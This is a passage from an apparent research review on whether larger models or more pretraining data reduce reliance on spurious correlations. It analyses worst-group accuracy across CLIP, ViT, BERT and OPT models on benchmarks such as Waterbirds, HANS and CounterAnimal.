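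The CLIP and SigLIP 2 results in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* form a rough grid of model size and pretraining data. At a fixed size, SigLIP 2 had 1.6 to 1.8 points higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than CLIP, about half of what either family gained from its smallest size to its largest. The gains from size and from model family were additive. But the families differ in training method as well as data, and the results don't come from ordinary training.

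Other studies vary only one of the two factors. LaBonte et al. and Pham et al. found gains on Waterbirds which show that a larger model can raise WGA without extra pretraining data. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses a single vision transformer and shows that extra pretraining data can also raise WGA when model size is fixed.

Ghosal and colleagues report WGA for a fuller grid, with three model sizes and two pretraining datasets in each of two families. We treat each DeiT as the ImageNet-1k version of the ViT of the same size, and use the earlier probit line through the six BiT networks to separate the effect of size from that of data. The last column shows how far each change moved a network relative to that line, rounded to whole points.

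| Change | Change in WGA (points) | Change in distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny to Base transformer, ImageNet-1k | +2.8 | −1 |
| Tiny to Base transformer, ImageNet-21k | +17.6 | 0 |
| ImageNet-1k to 21k, Tiny transformer | +29.9 | +19 |
| ImageNet-1k to 21k, Base transformer | +44.7 | +20 |
| BiT R50x1 to R50x3, ImageNet-1k | −3.2 | −4 |
| BiT R50x1 to R50x3, ImageNet-21k | +5.4 | −1 |
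| ImageNet-1k to 21k, BiT R50x1 | +11.6 | 0 |
| ImageNet-1k to 21k, BiT R50x3 | +20.2 | +3 |

Increasing model size never raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by more than in-distribution accuracy predicted, even where WGA rose by 17.6 points. Size also improved WGA much more with the larger pretraining dataset, so a study that used only ImageNet-1k could wrongly conclude that size hardly matters for WGA. Changing the pretraining data had larger effects, and it raised the transformers' WGA by about 20 points more than in-distribution accuracy predicted.

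Several things weaken that last result. The DeiTs and ViTs also differ in how their pretraining images were altered. The BiT networks can't confirm the result, because their points form two clusters, one for each dataset, that largely set the slope of the line, so any surplus from data would be hidden. The horizontal axis is probably plain average test accuracy again, not ID accuracy. Part of the 17.6-point gain from size also arose because the Tiny network was too small for the task, getting only 81.6% of its worst group right even on the training images. From Small to Base, WGA rose by only 3.8 points.

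Pretraining data also seems to matter in ordinary ImageNet classification. *Spurious Features Everywhere* compared versions of the same EfficientNetV2, ViT and ConvNeXt networks with different pretraining, and ImageNet-21k generally made them less vulnerable to spurious features. Part of the benefit disappeared when the networks were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Similarly, Andreassen and colleagues found that a BiT network lost about one point of peak effective robustness when it was trained on ImageNet-1k between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10. The ConvNeXt-Large, however, did better on Waterbirds with the extra ImageNet-1k stage, so the grid may need to include the order of pretraining datasets as a separate variable. For text, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports gains from both more pretraining data and larger models, especially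 when minority examples are scarce.

None of these comparisons separates the general benefit of more data from the benefit of having seen birds in pretraining. A direct test would pretrain two networks on ImageNet-22k, one with the bird categories removed and the other with an equal number of randomly chosen non-bird images removed. If only the network that had seen no birds lost its lead on Waterbirds, the cause would be class overlap between ImageNet-22k and Waterbirds. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether larger networks depend on the overlap more than smaller ones do.

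## Do language models and zero-shot vision-language models show the same pattern?

The networks discussed so far all learned from the benchmark's own training data, if only through a new last layer. Many newer models can be used without this training. A user gives a language model a prompt, which contains an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples, without changing the model's weights. Similarly, CLIP can do zero-shot classification by comparing a photograph with sentences such as "A photo of flamingo" and choosing the closest match.

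### In-distribution accuracy without a training set

In-distribution (ID) accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it is undefined for a model that never trained on the task. For example, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP had a Waterbirds accuracy of 99.1% for landbirds on land, 90.5% for landbirds on water, 88.3% for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for waterbirds on land. These average about 96% when weighted by the groups' shares of the Waterbirds training set and 87% when weighted equally. Neither average is CLIP's ID accuracy, because CLIP trained on neither mix, but its worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 70.1% with either weighting.

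Researchers instead use accuracy on a standard test set or on ordinary items, so a model's distance from the trend has a different meaning. Part of a fine-tuned model's score on a standard test comes from training on similar examples. A prompted model with the same score had no such training, so it may well do better on other data and lie above the trend whatever its size. Shi and colleagues' correction for different training data addresses the same kind of mismatch.

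The spurious association also has a different origin, either pretraining or the examples in the prompt. Associations from pretraining are hard to trace. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area. But it calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models were trained on the dataset in question.

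### Fine-tuned language models need counterexamples

Fine-tuned language models still have an ID accuracy, so they are the easiest to compare with the image networks. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but had about ten times as much pretraining text. They fine-tuned both on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut. A second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it in MultiNLI, but often doesn't in HANS. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists."

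They report accuracy on both test sets but do not fit a trend. We calculated the last two columns of the table below using a probit line through the two Base models.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) | Predicted HANS accuracy (%) | Distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | used for the line | – |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | used for the line | – |
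| BERT-Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | +2.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 80.6 | −3.5 |

Both Large models beat their Base versions on HANS, but one lies above the line and the other below it. The Large models didn't show a surplus in the earlier MultiNLI example either, where negation was the cue. BERT-Base's accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs, so the line is uncertain.

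Training length mattered more than size here. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. To show the effect of shorter training, Tu and colleagues cite an earlier BERT-Base result of 84.0% on MultiNLI and 53.8% on HANS. The HANS accuracy is 6.7 points below our line.

The gains on HANS depended on a few counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI has 393,000 training pairs, and only 727 of them have a second sentence that reuses words from the first without following from it. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap, 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. RoBERTa-Large seemed slightly less affected, but it still needed counterexamples.

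The results were different when models had to decide whether two questions with the same words in a different order, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", mean the same thing. BERT-Large scored 40.1% on this challenge set and BERT-Base 36.1%, but a BERT trained from random weights scored 40.6% despite much lower ID accuracy. Challenge-set accuracy therefore did not clearly rise with ID accuracy, so there was no upward trend to compare the larger model against. Tu and colleagues think these sentences are too complex to learn from the few counterexamples available, since even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 such pairs had difficulty reaching 90%.

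### Question answering across 350 models

A much larger study, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), did control for ordinary accuracy. It tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The standard test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the shifted tests were 15 other question-answering datasets. The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and measured effective robustness relative to a trend fitted to fully fine-tuned models.

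For fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models of different sizes, effective robustness wasn't strongly related to the number of parameters. Models within each family shared the same architecture and pretraining text, so this is good evidence that the larger models mostly followed the trend. However, the 15 datasets differ from SQuAD in many ways, such as topic and question style. They don't isolate a spurious feature, and average accuracy over them isn't worst-group accuracy.

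Prompted models were well above the trend. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model that saw only a few examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Fine-tuning seems to remove this robustness advantage. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, scores on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell. A large prompted model can therefore have higher effective robustness than a small fine-tuned one for reasons unrelated to size.

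Two results do suggest that size may help. Among models fine-tuned on a few examples in prompt form, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, each with over a billion parameters, had higher effective robustness than the rest. The other models were all smaller, but many also had a different architecture, so Awadalla and colleagues couldn't tell whether size or architecture was responsible. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, prompted models had no general advantage, but GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT still beat the other models.

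### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The closest image equivalent to Waterbirds is CounterAnimal, a dataset that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* to test what CLIP learns from its pretraining data. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife observation website, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy changed by more than five points between backgrounds. The common group (7,174 images) shows each kind of animal on the background where the model did best, and the counter group (5,926 images) shows it on the background where the model did worst. An early version of the paper calls these groups easy and hard. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

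The common group takes the place of ID data here. When Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same pretraining data, the larger ones lost less accuracy from the common group to the other group. They conclude that size makes CLIP more robust, and report that effective robustness also increases with size.

We fitted a probit line to the eight smallest CLIP models, because a shrinking drop alone doesn't show that larger models gain more worst-group accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. We left out models that share the selecting model's backbone (ViT-B/32) or pretraining data (LAION-400M). The table shows some of the results. LAION-2B has about two billion captioned images, while DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are more strictly filtered.

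| CLIP backbone | Pretraining data | Common group (%) | Counter group (%) | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | used for the line |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | −0.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | +0.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | −0.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | +1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | used for the line |
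| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-50x64 | OpenAI | 80.3 | 66.8 | +2.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | +1.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 88.6 | 79.1 | +2.3 |

From ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14 on LAION-2B, accuracy on the counter group rose by almost 24 points, and the trend line accounts for nearly all of that gain. The 12 larger models averaged about one point above the line. The eight small models range from 2.3 points below it to 2.6 above, so a surplus of one or two points is unremarkable. On linear axes, the larger models' average surplus would be 2.3 points.

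The version of the DFN-5B model that takes larger images (384 pixels on each side) has the highest surplus, 3.9 points. The version that takes normal-sized images has a surplus of 2.3 points, so part of the 3.9 comes from image size.

Including the selecting model's relatives in the reference trend would create a false effect of size. The selecting model lies 9.7 points below our line, as we would expect, because its mistakes determined which photographs went into the counter group. Three other models with the same backbone but different pretraining data lie 3 to 5 points below the line. All four are small, so including them would pull down the lower end of the line and make large models look better. Wang and colleagues also left out this backbone and LAION-400M when they studied scale.

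More pretraining data had little effect on its own. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B scored only one point higher on the counter group than one pretrained on LAION-400M. Filtered data helped much more, raising the same backbone's counter-group accuracy to 64.2% with DataComp-1B and 70.6% with DFN-2B. But common-group accuracy rose too, and both models scored slightly lower on the counter group than a line fitted to the other six small models predicts, so better data did not lift CLIP above the trend.

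The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. Replacing the plain "A photo of…" with the prompts that OpenAI wrote for CLIP raised the accuracy of the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 by 5.0 points on the counter group but only 0.9 on the common group. Fine-tuned networks don't involve a choice of prompt, but a fair comparison of zero-shot models of different sizes needs the same prompts for every model.

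### ImageNet models with the same accuracy

Wang and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet and describe them as more robust than CLIP on these photographs. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the common group gives a less uniform result.

| ImageNet model, common / counter (%) | CLIP model, common / counter (%) | ImageNet model's lead on the counter group (points) |
|---|---|---|
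| VGG-11, 73.4 / 56.1 | ViT-B/32, LAION-2B, 72.9 / 48.7 | +7.4 |
| VGG-11, 73.4 / 56.1 | ViT-B/16, OpenAI, 73.1 / 56.6 | −0.4 |
| ViT-B/32, 79.8 / 64.4 | ResNet-50x64, OpenAI, 80.3 / 66.8 | −2.4 |
| ViT-B/16, 85.0 / 75.0 | ViT-B/16, DFN-2B, 85.0 / 70.6 | +4.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 89.1 / 81.5 | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B, 89.3 / 79.9 | +1.6 |

The largest lead is over a CLIP model with the same backbone as the one used to select the photographs. The other leads are smaller, and in two comparisons the order is reversed. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that on test sets designed around ImageNet models, CLIP generalises far better than ImageNet models with matched performance, even when its pretraining data excludes the images most similar to the test images. Which family looks more robust therefore depends partly on which family's mistakes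 were used to build the test.

### Is the background to blame?

The two groups in CounterAnimal can differ in more than background, because they contain different photographs. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined this in *Concept Regions Matter*, using heatmaps of the image regions that drive CLIP's answers. They found, for example, that flamingos have different poses in the two groups.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the counter group. Agarwal and colleagues attribute only 6.2% and 7.3% to the background, and most of the rest to confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. If those percentages are shares of the errors, background mistakes account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. This may understate the background's effect, since a background can change a close decision between two cats even when the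 heatmap is centred on the animal.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests a method meant to isolate the object from its background. For two large CLIP models with filtered pretraining data, the gap between the groups was about 10 points for one and 6 for the other, with or without the method. So even a clear surplus on CounterAnimal would not show that a larger CLIP model relies less on backgrounds, because it might just be better at telling similar animals apart.

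Two other studies of vision-language models don't settle the question about size. In *From What to How* (2025), larger CLIP models were better at separating a class from both misleading and unrelated images, but the comparison doesn't adjust one improvement for the other. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models with questions about images, covering 124 kinds of spurious correlation. The best model scored 37.1%, but that figure covers only difficult items.

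### Shortcuts placed in the prompt

Larger language models sometimes do worse when the misleading cue is in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four solved examples and added a meaningless trigger to those with one of the labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test items with the other label, so a model that relied on the trigger would answer wrongly.

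One study tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, and concluded that larger models rely more on the shortcut. The GPT-2 comparison is poor evidence for this because the smaller model was already close to guessing on clean items, so its accuracy had little room to fall. With the word trigger, average accuracy fell by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 33.7 points for the larger one.

The OPT models give a better test because all of them could do the tasks. The table compares the smallest model (1.3 billion parameters) with the largest (13 billion). We calculated the last two columns by subtracting the published drops from the clean accuracies.

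| Task | Clean accuracy, small → large (%) | With misleading word (%) | With misleading sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews | 90.1 → 96.0 | 84.3 → 75.4 | 68.3 → 62.3 |
| MR, film reviews | 83.2 → 91.6 | 67.0 → 76.0 | 65.7 → 60.5 |
| CR, product reviews | 90.1 → 92.3 | 82.3 → 67.9 | 40.3 → 57.7 |
| OLID, offensive posts | 73.2 → 80.1 | 67.7 → 65.0 | 43.9 → 48.0 |

The larger model had higher clean accuracy on every task but lower accuracy with the misleading trigger in five of the eight comparisons. Tang and colleagues report clean accuracy without controlling for it, but if accuracy with the trigger normally rises with clean accuracy, the larger model falls below the trend in those five cases. It did better with the trigger in the other three, and the pattern isn't consistent across model sizes. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

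This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains of larger fine-tuned models on HANS. MultiNLI contains counterexamples to its shortcut, whereas every example with the trigger in Tang and colleagues' prompts has the same label, so the trigger predicts the label perfectly within the prompt. Larger models may be better at detecting that pattern. Even one triggered example among eight caused a large drop in accuracy. A useful follow-up would add an example that pairs the trigger with the other label and test whether larger models abandon the shortcut sooner.

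Associations from pretraining can also become more harmful as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The organisers identified one cause as models' tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. The contest shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are, because entrants were looking for them.

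Further training on examples of good answers can also introduce a shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after training on data with a spurious correlation of 10% or 90%. On one instruction-following task, when the models were trained on preferred and rejected answers, raising the correlation to 90% lowered the largest model's accuracy more, from 42.4% to 38.2%, but it stayed above the smallest model's, which fell from 37.4% to 35.8%. When the models were trained to imitate example answers, the largest scored 31.4% at the 90% level, below the smallest model's 33.8%. These differences are small, and without a trend against ordinary accuracy, we can't tell whether size helped or hurt.
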